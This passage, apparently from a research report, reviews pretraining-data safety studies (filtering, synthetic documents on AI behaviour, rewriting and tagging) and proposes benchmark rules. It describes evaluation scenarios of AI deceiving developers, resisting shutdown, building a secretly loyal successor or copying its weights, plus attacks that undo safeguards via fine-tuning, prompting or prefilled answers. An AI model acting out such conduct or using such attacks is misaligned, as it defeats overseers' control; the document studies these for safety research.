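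This failure matters for a benchmark track that lets entrants add text, because documents on the forget domain, even false ones, may teach the model how to answer the test questions. Added text may still be useful for safety, since Tice and colleagues' successful documents were about how AI systems behave and did not try to replace facts.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. To measure how well, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the threat-related papers and had Claude write a difficult question about each. In the closed-book test, the model saw only the question. In the open-book test, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models scored near chance on the closed-book test and close to the reference model on the open-book test. Connecting an open-weight model to a search engine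 is much like giving it the open-book test, except that it has to find the right page first.

Circuit breaking did better here because it interferes with the processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. Combining it with filtering gave a model that lacked the hazardous knowledge and also failed to use the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking without adversarial training lowered the strongly filtered model's MMLU score by a further 3.8 points. When the team fine-tuned the models before giving them the abstracts, every defence failed, including the combined ones.

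The open-book result is less of a problem for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users.

A benchmark should include an open-book test but should not reward low scores on it. An entrant could lower the score by removing so much biology from the training data that the model no longer understood an abstract, which would also make it useless to a biology student. It would be better to publish the open-book score as a warning about what a model can still do after filtering.

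### O'Brien's reassessment

In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that the paper had probably been too favourable to filtering. He thought it focused on showing what filtering could do, when it should have stressed that filtering is insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune on the missing text or put it in the prompt. He cited Deep Ignorance itself and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) for this. He now wants developers to invest in methods that would stop a model from learning the dangerous material at all, or from reasoning about it in the prompt, which he regards as unsolved scientific problems.

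O'Brien changed his mind because of progress in AI, not because of a new experiment. In a footnote to the longer version, he and his colleagues had argued that if an attacker can give a model a search tool, the model adds little, since the attacker could do the search without it. He now thinks this argument relied too much on the chatbots of 2025. He notes that he knows how to program, yet a group of Claude agents running his experiments around the clock still helps him enormously. By the same reasoning, an agent could greatly help someone who already has all the relevant papers.

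When the University of Oxford (2025) announced the results, Casper said that a model trained this way "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That overstates the results, since the filtered models did improve during fine-tuning. In their own summary, O'Brien and colleagues more carefully claimed resistance to tampering, which they distinguished from robustness, and said they did not expect the effect of filtering to last through unlimited training on good data.

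The measurements are still valid, and filtering still outlasted circuit breaking by a wide margin. But the reassessment changes how far a good score can support a decision to release a model. Even if a benchmark ranked filters fairly, developers could wrongly take first place to mean that a model was safe to release.

### What the suite standardised and what it left out

The suite provides much of what a knowledge track would need. Its 18 models share the same architecture, token budget and hyperparameters, and many come with checkpoints saved during training. O'Brien and colleagues also released the robust and cloze question sets, so others can score their own models the same way.

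Other researchers have reused the models. *Bergson* (2026), which describes software for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, fine-tuned the strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, mostly from the threat-related papers. Retraining without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the loss on the biosecurity evaluation by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. The useful information seems to be concentrated in a small part of the text, which fits the extra-weak filter's surprisingly large effect.

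Several things are missing that a competition would have to add.

- The filtered models had no instruction tuning, so the study can't show whether ordinary post-training would bring back some of the missing knowledge.
- Biology was the only hazard. It has a distinctive vocabulary that a blocklist can find, whereas text about breaking into computers shares most of its terms with ordinary programming.
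- All the models were the same size, and they knew less than comparable open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 65% on the robust questions, against the reference model's 43%. A more capable model might work out some missing facts from what remained.
- The suite has only one model per filter, and it lacks a control model that lost the same amount of text at random.
- There were no outside entrants. The same team built the filters, chose the tests and designed the attacks, and it deliberately did little tuning, to avoid fitting the filters to the test. People competing for a high score would have the opposite incentive.

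## The alignment pretraining suite: dispositions before and after a shared post-training stage

Deep Ignorance measured what models know, and Tice and colleagues used nearly the same recipe to measure how models are disposed to act. Geodesic Research, a non-profit in Cambridge, England, released their study in January 2026.

The study tests an idea called self-fulfilling misalignment. Misalignment here means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. The internet has many stories and essays about misaligned AI systems. A model trained on this text may learn that AIs behave this way, and do the same once it is told that it is an AI.

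### Four models and one recipe

The four main models match the Deep Ignorance models in size and number of training tokens. Tice and colleagues also copied most of the settings, but changed the midtraining mixture, the learning rate and the midtraining context length. Two projects have therefore already worked from one recipe, which is encouraging for a benchmark, although they were not independent because O'Brien worked on both.

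The models differ only in the text about AI in their training data. The reference model was trained on ordinary text. For the filtered model, software dropped every document that contained a term such as "OpenAI" or "Skynet", or that combined a word for an intelligent machine with a negative word such as "deceives". The team accepted many false alarms because it wanted to catch all 230 of its labelled examples of machines in conflict with people. One discarded document was a news report about a public discussion of military ethics.

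The other two models were trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their tokens. Two commercial language models generated these documents as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film summaries, each describing an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI takes the harmful action in the documents used to train one model, and declines, often after considering why the action is tempting, in those used to train the other.

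### The scenario questions

To measure dispositions, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one harmful one. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' specification, or make it appear faithful while being loyal to the model's own values. The harmful option usually offers some advantage, such as more power or a longer life for the system.

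The questions come in two sets. Claude based the 2,671 Articles questions on blog posts, essays and podcasts about AI risk, and the 1,503 Textbook questions on an introductory textbook. The synthetic documents describe situations from the Articles questions only, so the Textbook questions are the fairer test.

Small models often favour whichever option comes first, so the team asked each base model every question in eight ways, using four wordings with the options in both orders. The misalignment rate is the share of answers in which the model chose the harmful action, and a model that picked at random would score 50%.

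The questions can distinguish good conduct from bad in a capable model. GPT-5.2 chose the harmful action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The same result shows that the right answers are obvious, so strong models' rates of harmful choices will cluster near zero.

| Model | Articles, base | Textbook, base | Articles, post-trained | Textbook, post-trained |
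|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 38.8% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| Documents about harmful AI | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 9.6% |

The post-trained models in this table received the instruction "You are an AI assistant" before each question. The standard errors are about 2 points or less, but they cover only differences between wordings, not between training runs.

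Among the base models, good examples beat filtering by 22 points on the Articles questions and by 16 on the Textbook questions. The evidence that documents about harmful AI do damage is weaker than it first appears in the table. The model trained on them chose the harmful action on 51% of the Articles questions, which is about chance, and did no worse than the reference model on the Textbook questions. Two other models, trained on such documents only late in training, provide better evidence. They chose the harmful action on 67% and 74% of the Articles questions, well above chance.

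### What survived post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, which followed the procedure for Olmo 3 without its final reinforcement learning. The team used 2.15 million example answers and then about 260,000 preference pairs. Its method for the pairs was direct preference optimisation, which in its standard form minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]),

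where y₊ is the better answer and y₋ the worse one, π is the probability the model now gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this step began. The constant β, which the team set to 5, controls how strongly the method discourages large changes. Since π₀ differs from model to model, identical pairs move each model away from its own starting point and do not pull all of them towards a common one. A shared post-training stage can therefore preserve differences between entries even when every setting is the same.

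The differences largely survived post-training. On the Articles questions, the model trained on good examples was 36 points better than the reference model before post-training and 29 points better afterwards. Post-training changed the rates of these two models and the filtered one by only a few points, and slightly raised the two rates that started lowest. But it removed most of the differences between the models on a separate test of personality traits such as narcissism and psychopathy.

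The model trained on documents about harmful AI throughout was the worst of the four as a base model, but after post-training it was, surprisingly, 14 points better than the reference model. The two models given such documents only late in training ended up 6 or 7 points worse than the reference model, as one would expect. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for the first model's improvement, and with one run per model, it could be an accident of training. OpenAI saw something similar in an experiment where documents about bad behaviour sometimes made models behave better than documents about good behaviour did. It suggested that either kind may make misalignment a more familiar concept, which later training can then use.

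#### When the documents arrive

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the good examples later. They trained one model on about 500 million tokens of these examples during midtraining only, and another on the same amount in a short extra stage at the end.

| Good examples added | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Extra stage at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% |

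These are Articles scores, and the post-trained models were given no statement about their role. The extra stage nearly matched the full treatment with about a tenth of the synthetic text, so the method is practical for a developer who already has a base model.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) found a larger advantage for starting early. They inserted short first-person comments, written to follow a set of principles, into about 10% of the training documents of a 3-billion-parameter model. Models that saw the comments from the beginning made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, but models that saw them only at the end did not. Late insertion was enough to make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Both the early and late models trained on exactly the same comments, which makes this comparison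 cleaner than the one in Tice and colleagues' study, where the amount of text changed along with the timing.

#### Later fine-tuning and loss of ability

An early draft of the study reported that harmless fine-tuning on about 120 million tokens sent some models back to their base-model misalignment rates. Models with good early training did not get worse, which would have been a strong argument for intervening in pretraining. The authors withdrew the claim, saying they had mostly been "reading tea leaves", after they repeated the test with a slightly different mixture and 728 million tokens of coding problems and multiple-choice questions. In the repeat, all the models roughly kept the rates they had after post-training.

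Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, a phenomenon known as emergent misalignment. None of the pretraining interventions consistently protected against it. An entry could therefore have an excellent disposition score but no more tamper resistance than the reference model.

Average accuracy on seven ability tests was 49% for the reference model and 45% for the model trained on good examples throughout. Most of the difference came from two tests of reasoning and common sense, where the latter model scored 11 points lower on each. The model trained on bad examples lost 12 points on one of these tests and 5 on the other, so the content of the documents is unlikely to be the whole cause. Without repeated runs, it is impossible to say how much of the loss was due to chance.

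### Does post-training matter more?

Before the study appeared, AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, argued in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025) that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values. It pointed to Anthropic's Claude, which behaves like the assistant it was trained to be and not like a robot from science fiction. It also cited an Anthropic experiment in which fake documents describing Claude as a habitual cheat made the model cheat more, but even simple post-training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the effect. The organisation expected reinforcement learning to take a growing share of the computing budget, and so to have more influence over models' values.

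A reader objected that a model may fall back on characters from its pretraining text in situations its post-training did not cover, and gave the example of flattery that turns into encouraging a user's delusions. AI Futures Project replied that flattery more likely comes from human raters who prefer friendly answers. The reader accepted this but thought pretraining might still determine which other traits accompany the flattery. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a result consistent with that view. Two models that received identical fine-tuning adopted different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they were midtrained on.

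Tice and colleagues' 29-point gap is a weak answer to AI Futures Project. About 110,000 of their 2.15 million post-training example answers were about safety, and these came from datasets that mainly teach a model how to handle harmful or inappropriate requests. The pretraining documents instead covered what an AI does when it could deceive its developers or gain power. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their safety data did not target the risks in their questions. The study therefore shows that a disposition can survive post-training that mostly does not target it.

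The benefit might also be much smaller for a stronger reference model. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 scored 13.6% on the Articles questions with the same prompt, close to the 12.4% of Tice and colleagues' best main model. Olmo 3 had far more pretraining and an extra stage of reinforcement learning, but it wasn't trained on any of their documents.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when post-training opposes midtraining. Its models play a dispatcher who chooses a crew for a trading voyage. Some were midtrained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. All then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the charter and profit later favoured different crews, the charter-trained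 model followed the charter in 90% of its choices, and the profit-trained model followed profit in 92%.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following in the first model fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the second fell from 92% to 46%, even though the midtraining corpus was thousands of times larger than the set of replacement examples.

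The effect of charter midtraining also depended on the training method. In a different model, it raised charter-following by 34% when the model learned the task by imitation, but by only 8% when it learned by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When allowed to reason in writing, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the profitable crew anyway.

The experiment used a made-up world and a narrow task, and the authors say that their methods may not match those of the leading developers. But it is enough to show that a good disposition does not always survive later training. Geodesic Research, which has drawn a similar conclusion, now calls alignment pretraining "not a one-size-fits-all solution" and is testing whether good midtraining and early post-training can withstand long reinforcement learning on realistic tasks.

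### Does filtering remove text that a model needs?

Some early readers of Tice and colleagues' study worried about the filtered model, because most of what a model could learn about whether an AI's action is good or bad comes from people discussing AI. If a developer removes every description of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its training task to get a high score, the model may be less likely to try it. But if the model discovers reward hacking anyway and training rewards it, the model will lack the context to treat it as a narrow fault and may learn something worse.

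The authors agreed that developers should not remove all this text, and added that a model trained without it would be worse at helping with safety research or advising the public about AI. Their results also make filtering hard to justify for this purpose. When a model's data included the good examples throughout training, filtering the rest of the text changed its rate after post-training by only about 2 points, and the direction of the change depended on the prompt.

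Another reader raised a problem that would be hard to detect with a benchmark. Today's models are trained on so much text about villainous AI that a small fault in training can make them misbehave in obvious ways, which alerts the developer. A model with a strong expectation that AI systems are good might have the same fault but behave well otherwise, so the developer could miss it. No one has tested this, but it is a reason to test for specific faults as well as general good conduct.

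### Do two-option questions predict behaviour?

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are simplistic. They chose them because a 6.9-billion-parameter model cannot carry out long tasks with tools, which would be a more realistic test. Simple questions make it possible to test small models, but the answers may not predict how a larger model behaves while carrying out a task.

OpenAI's results suggest that they often don't. In its agent tests, the documents made no significant difference on average. OpenAI also ran chat tests on matters such as deception in real conversations and willingness to blackmail someone. The model trained on good documents scored about the same as the one trained on bad documents on all but two of these tests, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. OpenAI noted that such documents might improve scores by making a model better at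 recognising tests.

Baines and colleagues found that after the 2% of contrary examples had reversed the charter-trained model's choices, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Asking the model about its values would therefore not have revealed the change.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* turned the questions into open-ended prompts and used them alongside five other tests of broad misbehaviour. In one of those five, a customer offers to let the model copy its own weights to another computer if it runs a malicious database command. The paper's midtraining method reduced misbehaviour in a model of 120 billion parameters, but did not do so reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family. A ranking of dispositions at one model size may therefore be a poor guide to the ranking at another.

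A benchmark should keep the two-option questions for its small models, where they give a clear signal with little compute. At the largest scale, it should add open-ended prompts and a few simple tasks that require the model to act, and report those scores separately.

### Which stage to score

Organisers could score dispositions in the base model, after one fixed post-training recipe, or after several. Tice and colleagues' results test each choice, because their pretraining documents and post-training safety data had different targets.

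Scoring only base models takes the least compute and avoids the mismatch. It works if the aim is to separate good entries from bad ones. Across all 11 models in the study, the rank correlation between base and post-trained scores is 0.79 on the Articles questions. But entrants will mostly submit variations on a good idea. Among the six models trained on good examples, the correlation is −0.14, so base scores don't usefully predict which will be best after post-training. They also favour entrants who put their documents last. The model given an extra stage at the end was the best of the six before post-training, with a misalignment rate under 1%, but it was not the best afterwards.

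Testing entries after one fixed post-training recipe brings the tested models closer to those people use, but the organisers' choice of post-training data would determine how hard the test is. General data like Tice and colleagues' does little to counter a disposition, so the disposition will seem durable, while data that closely targets it could erase the differences between entries.

A single recipe can also be unfair to some entries. Minder and colleagues found that the benefits of their comments shrank when the post-training answers did not match the character that the comments had established. They had written matching answers for their main models. A benchmark entrant could not do this, so a method that works well with suitable post-training might score poorly.

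Several recipes with the spread reported is the best choice. Three would cover the main disagreements.

1. The general recipe uses example answers and preference pairs like those for Olmo 3, with ordinary safety data.
2. The targeted recipe adds examples about the AI's own conduct, such as admitting mistakes and accepting shutdown.
3. The reasoning recipe follows the general one with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and no further safety data.

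For each recipe r, the score would be the gain

Gᵣ = m₀,ᵣ − mᵣ,

where m₀,ᵣ is the misalignment rate of the reference model after that recipe and mᵣ is the entry's rate. The benchmark should publish all three gains and rank entries by the smallest. If an entry's gain disappears under the targeted recipe, a developer could get the same benefit from a small number of post-training examples. If it disappears under the reasoning recipe, AI Futures Project's argument holds for that entry. All entries might end up tied near zero, which would be disappointing but worth knowing.

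Tice and colleagues' models show why the spread matters. Relative to the reference model, the documents about harmful AI gave a gain of −6 points before post-training and +14 after. Either number alone would mislead a developer because the effect is unstable. The filtered model is much more predictable, with gains of 14 and 10 points.

The first two extra recipes would add little to the compute needed for an entry. Tice and colleagues' imitation stage used about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used in pretraining and midtraining. The third recipe uses reinforcement learning, which takes more compute, so the organisers could reserve it for entries that do well on the others.

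### What the organisers would have to fix

For every recipe, the organisers would have to publish and freeze the following before entries open.

- **The examples and their order.** They should list separately any examples that show how an AI treats its developers or users, and check them for contradictions, since 164 examples were enough to reverse a disposition in Baines and colleagues' experiment.
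- **The training method and settings.** These include the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the maximum length of an answer and the point at which training stops.
- **The chat format.** Entrants need to know how the recipe marks the assistant's turn and what sort of character its answers present, so that they can write pretraining documents to match.
- **The prompts used in testing.** Telling the post-trained reference model that it was "helpful, honest, and harmless", instead of just an AI assistant, lowered its misalignment rate from 41.0% to 33.5%. That is nearly as large as the effect of filtering.
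- **The number of repeated runs.** Post-training is cheap enough to repeat with at least three random seeds. This would not show how much pretraining varies, but it would catch some accidental results.
- **A check for hazardous knowledge.** Tice and colleagues' example answers include about 100,000 on scientific subjects. If the same stage serves entries that removed dangerous biology, the organisers must make sure that it does not teach some of it back.

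## Safety Pretraining and the timing study: what entrants may do to the data

Developers can change training data in ways besides deleting or adding documents. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also rewrote unsafe text and tagged harmful passages. Several of them later studied when in training such material should first appear. A benchmark's organisers would have to decide which of these operations to allow, since each can change a score for reasons that have little to do with safety.

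### Rewriting, refusals and tags

Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text. Two classifiers scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5, and the higher of the two scores determined a document's treatment.

- Llama 3.1 8B rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 to explain why their content was sensitive. In one of the paper's examples of rewriting, a web page about postcards of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child.
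- Documents with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and gives its reasons. Llama then turned these dialogues into short educational articles, which the team calls moral education.
- Some models also saw a special tag in unsafe passages, at random positions amounting to 5% of the passage's length.

After ordinary safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request, so the team compared them after also fine-tuning them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on harmless data like this often weakens refusals. The second column shows how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded after this fine-tuning.

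| Pretraining text | Attack success | Average of nine ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not given |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus tags | about 8% | not given |

Training only on the safest text made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. They credit moral education with the largest gain, but it lowered the attack success rate by 5.1 points, while the refusal dialogues lowered it by 8.5. Each row of their table includes everything in the rows above it except the unfiltered one, so the table can't show what the moral education articles would achieve without the dialogues.

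Some of the fall from 20% to 8% in the last row may be due to post-training, because the team put tagged examples into the post-training of the tagged models only. Tagged post-training was not enough after standard pretraining, where attacks still succeeded about 30% of the time, but the team did not try it on the model in the row above. The ability scores are weak evidence that the interventions did not reduce ability. The models scored 27% to 29% on MMLU, barely above guessing, so they had little academic knowledge to lose.

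### What other teams found

In an appendix to Deep Ignorance, O'Brien and colleagues tested two of these models, the one trained on unfiltered text and a filtered one. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to 1,218 steps of fine-tuning on harmful answers, and it was much more vulnerable when the prompt contained examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Circuit breaking worked well on both models. The results fit their conjecture that filtering can prevent a model from learning precise facts but not from becoming generally willing to help with harm. They did not test the models that had learned from rewritten text, refusals or tags.

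Two other teams tested SafeLM, the released model that combines all the interventions. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on harmful examples, and attacks then succeeded more than 75% of the time. This limits Maini and colleagues' result but doesn't contradict it, because they had claimed robustness only to harmless fine-tuning.

Minder and colleagues found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 14% to 17% for their own small models. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, this rate fell to 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. Much of the apparent effect of the pretraining data therefore depended on the post-training, which is another reason for all entries to use the same post-training.

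### When the interventions begin

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues trained four 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. One model received the rewritten documents, refusals and tags from the beginning. The other three started on safe text only and received these additions at different points: one after 20% of training, one after 60%, and one never. They also repeated the comparison without tags.

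The best starting point depended on how the team sampled text from the model. One method was top-k sampling, which picks each token at random from the k most likely tokens (here k = 10). The other was SafeBeam, which Maini and colleagues designed for tagged models. It keeps several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to produce the tag next, and continues with the most likely of the rest.

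| Test | Best start with top-k sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Attack strings optimised against each model | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam needs a strong association between the tag and harmful text, which takes a long time to build. They think a model used with ordinary sampling may benefit from learning general language first. Neither explanation accounts for the last row, where a later start was better even with SafeBeam.

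A later start also means fewer tokens of safety text, as the timing study acknowledges. It argues that timing must matter too, because more of this text did not consistently make models safer. That does not follow, because a moderate amount could be best regardless of when it is introduced. The error bands for attack success also cover only repeated sampling from the same models, not variation between training runs.

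The average ability score varied little, from 35.6% to 37.2%, but scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, differed widely. The model that received the interventions from the start scored 12.7%, and the one that received them after 60% of training scored 5.8%. Rewritten documents may have restored facts that the safe-only text lacked.

Minder and colleagues separate timing from quantity better in their comparison of early and late comments. They trained the late model first on the documents without comments, then, during midtraining, on the same documents with comments added. The second time, they calculated the loss only on the comments, so the late model processed more text than the early one but learned from the same tokens.

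The early model's advantage on moral dilemmas was about 4 points with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, and 19 points with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. If a benchmark tested timing only at its small scales, its users could wrongly conclude that timing hardly matters.

### Seven operations on training text

Several of the operations are easier to compare if the loss includes a weight wₜ for each token:

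L = −Σ wₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / Σ wₜ.

Ordinary training gives every token a weight of 1.

**Dropping** a document removes it from the training data, so the model neither receives it as input nor learns to predict it. Unless the rules specify what replaces dropped documents, the result mixes the effect of the missing subject with that of the replacement text. Entrants could also hide any performance lost to the filter by dropping badly written pages along with the dangerous ones.

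**Masking** a token means setting its weight to 0. The token still serves as context for later ones, but the model isn't trained to predict it. Minder and colleagues masked harmful documents in their filtered model so that its batches matched those of the unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford masked single tokens. Masking leaves less text to learn from. If the code divides the loss by the total number of tokens instead of by Σ wₜ, a heavily masked batch also produces a smaller update, much as a lower learning rate would.

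**Reweighting** text means changing its weight or repeating it. Gadre and colleagues allowed repetition in the original DataComp, where an entry was a list of image identifiers that could contain duplicates. In a safety benchmark, an entrant could repeat exam-like text to restore ability that the model lost because of a crude filter.

**Reordering** text means changing when the model trains on it. Putting good examples last, as in Tice and colleagues' extra stage, makes a base model look better than it is, so an entry with mediocre documents in a good order might beat one with good documents in random order.

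To **rewrite** a document is to replace it with a new version, which may carry over knowledge, refusals and clear prose from the model that wrote it but may also leave the danger in place. *Beyond Safe Data* includes an experiment in an invented world where drugs cause good or bad outcomes, and the harmful information is which drug to use to cause a given bad outcome. The team trained 135-million-parameter models on different versions of the text, then tried to extract this information by writing the start of each model's answer. The attack succeeded 31% of the time after filtering and 43% after rewriting. The model trained on filtered text could apparently work backwards from harmless statements about side effects. Filtering still did better than rewriting, the opposite of what Maini and colleagues found, though the rewriting used a fixed template and a better writer might do better.

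**Annotating** a document means keeping its text and inserting tags or comments. Annotation often works only if post-training or sampling uses those additions. *Beyond Safe Data* tested a method that inserts a verdict of safe or unsafe about every 100 words. Harmful fine-tuning raised attack success to only 7% when the developer could mix in some safety examples and prompt the model to begin with a verdict. Attack success reached 79.5% without those two measures, which nobody can impose on users of an open-weight model.

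Entrants **add** text when they include documents from outside the pool. If these documents come on top of the normal budget, the model also gets more training. Tice and colleagues added 5 billion synthetic tokens to 500 billion ordinary ones, so the models given these tokens trained for about 1% longer than the reference model. The extra training is unlikely to explain a large change in behaviour, but a competition can easily avoid it by requiring added text to replace an equal amount of other text.

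### Filling the gap left by deleted text

DataComp-LM's 7B-1x scale has a training budget of 138 billion tokens. Deleting 9% of a training set that size would leave an entrant with a gap of about 12.4 billion tokens.

Training on fewer tokens is the simplest option, but the model trained on filtered data then gets less training overall. If the learning rate follows a fixed schedule, training also stops before the rate has fallen as far as intended.

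Repeating the remaining text keeps the amount of training constant. If an entrant removes a fraction f of the tokens, the model trains on each remaining token 1/(1 − f) times on average, which is 1.1 times for 9% but twice for 50%. Tice and colleagues did this with 453.5 billion distinct tokens to reach a total of 500 billion.

Substitute text avoids repetition but changes the mixture. If random web pages replace biology papers, the model trains on less science, so a drop in its biology score may have little to do with losing the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent this in midtraining by using substitutes their classifier had cleared, but any hazardous text it missed went back into the data. Maini and colleagues used rewritten versions of the unsafe documents as substitutes.

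Masking, as in Minder and colleagues' filtered model, leaves every document in place and gives the cleanest match between batches, but fewer tokens contribute to the loss. In their case, the harmful documents made up 5.5% of the total.

The best default for a benchmark is to replace deleted documents with fresh text from the pool. Organisers would label every document with a broad subject and prepare a reserve list for each subject. When an entrant deletes a document, the next unused text on that subject would take its place in the training order, cut to the same length. All other documents would keep their positions. The control with random deletions would follow the same procedure. Every entry would process the same number of tokens, and entrants who mask tokens would also report how many contributed to the loss.

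### Tracks and limits on outside models

DataComp-LM's filtering and mixing tracks divide entries by where the text comes from. A safety benchmark should divide them by what entrants do to the text, because even DataComp-LM's filtering track allows paraphrasing.

| Track | What entrants may do | Main restriction | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Drop or mask | At most 15% of tokens; organisers supply replacements | Same amount removed at random |
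| Rewriting | Replace pool documents with new versions | At most 10% of tokens; no version longer than its original | Neutral paraphrases of the same documents |
| Addition | Add documents, copies, tags or comments | At most 3% of tokens, displacing other text | Same amount of neutral text added |
| Order | Choose when the model sees each document | Everyone uses the same documents, once each | Same documents in random order |

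The removal limit is well above what the filters of O'Brien et al., Tice et al. and Minder et al. took out. The addition limit allows Tice et al.'s documents, at about 1%, and Minder et al.'s comments, at 0.55%. Repeated pool documents count as additions, so entrants cannot use them to hide a loss of ability. In the order track, the shared documents would include a published set of safety texts, such as Maini et al.'s refusals.

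The benchmark should rank annotated entries by their scores under ordinary sampling, after the shared post-training. Entrants could also submit a second score obtained with a method such as SafeBeam, and the results would list that score separately.

Real developers will want to combine operations, so a fifth, open track could allow that. Entrants would have to repeat their 1B-1x run with each operation left out in turn. This would avoid a problem in Maini and colleagues' table, where the credit for each intervention depends on the order in which the team added them.

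Models trained on data from outside the pool need their own rules. DataComp-LM (Li et al.) lets entrants use such models to filter and paraphrase documents, but forbids using paraphrasing to replace pool documents with text the model has memorised. This rule is hard to enforce because organisers cannot easily tell where a sentence came from.

BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, has stricter rules. *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025) required outside models in its new interaction track to come from a list chosen by the organisers. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) keeps the list and counts any text these models generate towards the main track's 100-million-word limit. Entrants may not train on an outside model's probabilities for each token, which would pass on far more information than its text.

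A safety benchmark could adopt all three rules and add the following.

1. Outside models must have downloadable weights and a fixed version. Tice and colleagues' full collection of synthetic documents came from six models, two of them commercial services that their owners could change or withdraw.
2. Entrants may fine-tune a model that labels text, but must use rewriting models as released. Otherwise they could train a rewriter to insert material of their own.
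3. Entrants must submit their prompts, settings and random seeds, so that organisers can repeat the rewriting on a sample of documents.
4. All entrants get one common set of safety labels. Labellers can disagree badly. In Maini and colleagues' trials, a Llama model gave a harmless article about robotic sunglasses a score of 4, citing self-harm and radiation.

The amount of computation spent on outside models also needs a limit. Reading a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. Labelling D′ tokens with a model of N′ parameters therefore costs a fraction

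N′D′ / (3ND)

of the computation needed to train a model of N parameters on D tokens. One of Maini and colleagues' classifiers had 7 billion parameters. Running it over a text takes about 1.4 times as much computation as training their 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same text. With no limit, a wealthy entrant could win by using a better labeller, and the result would say little about which kinds of text to remove.

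A limit of 10% of training computation would be workable. At the 7B-1x scale, labelling the whole training set with a 0.6-billion-parameter classifier, the size used in *Beyond Safe Data*, would take about 3%. Rewriting 9% of the set with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 7%, counting reading and writing. At the smallest scale, the same rewriting would take more computation than training the model, so organisers should calculate the allowance per token as if every model had 6.9 billion parameters. The common labels would not count towards the allowance.

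## Token-level filtering: reporting capability cost as a frontier

Most filters have a threshold that the developer can adjust. A stricter setting removes more hazardous knowledge but usually removes more harmless knowledge too, so one pair of scores describes only one setting. Rathi and Radford trained models at a range of settings, so their work is a useful guide to reporting the whole trade-off. They also tested a finer filter than O'Brien and colleagues did, one that targets individual tokens and leaves the rest of the document unchanged.

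### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and medical genetics as medicine, but not public health, psychology or non-medical biochemistry. If a benchmark used a harmless subject like this, its organisers could publish the filter, the removed text and the trained models.

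Even medical knowledge was hard to measure in small models. In early trials, 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary web pages did badly on medical tests, so Rathi and Radford switched to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, to ensure that the reference model would have some medical knowledge to lose.

### How to label a token

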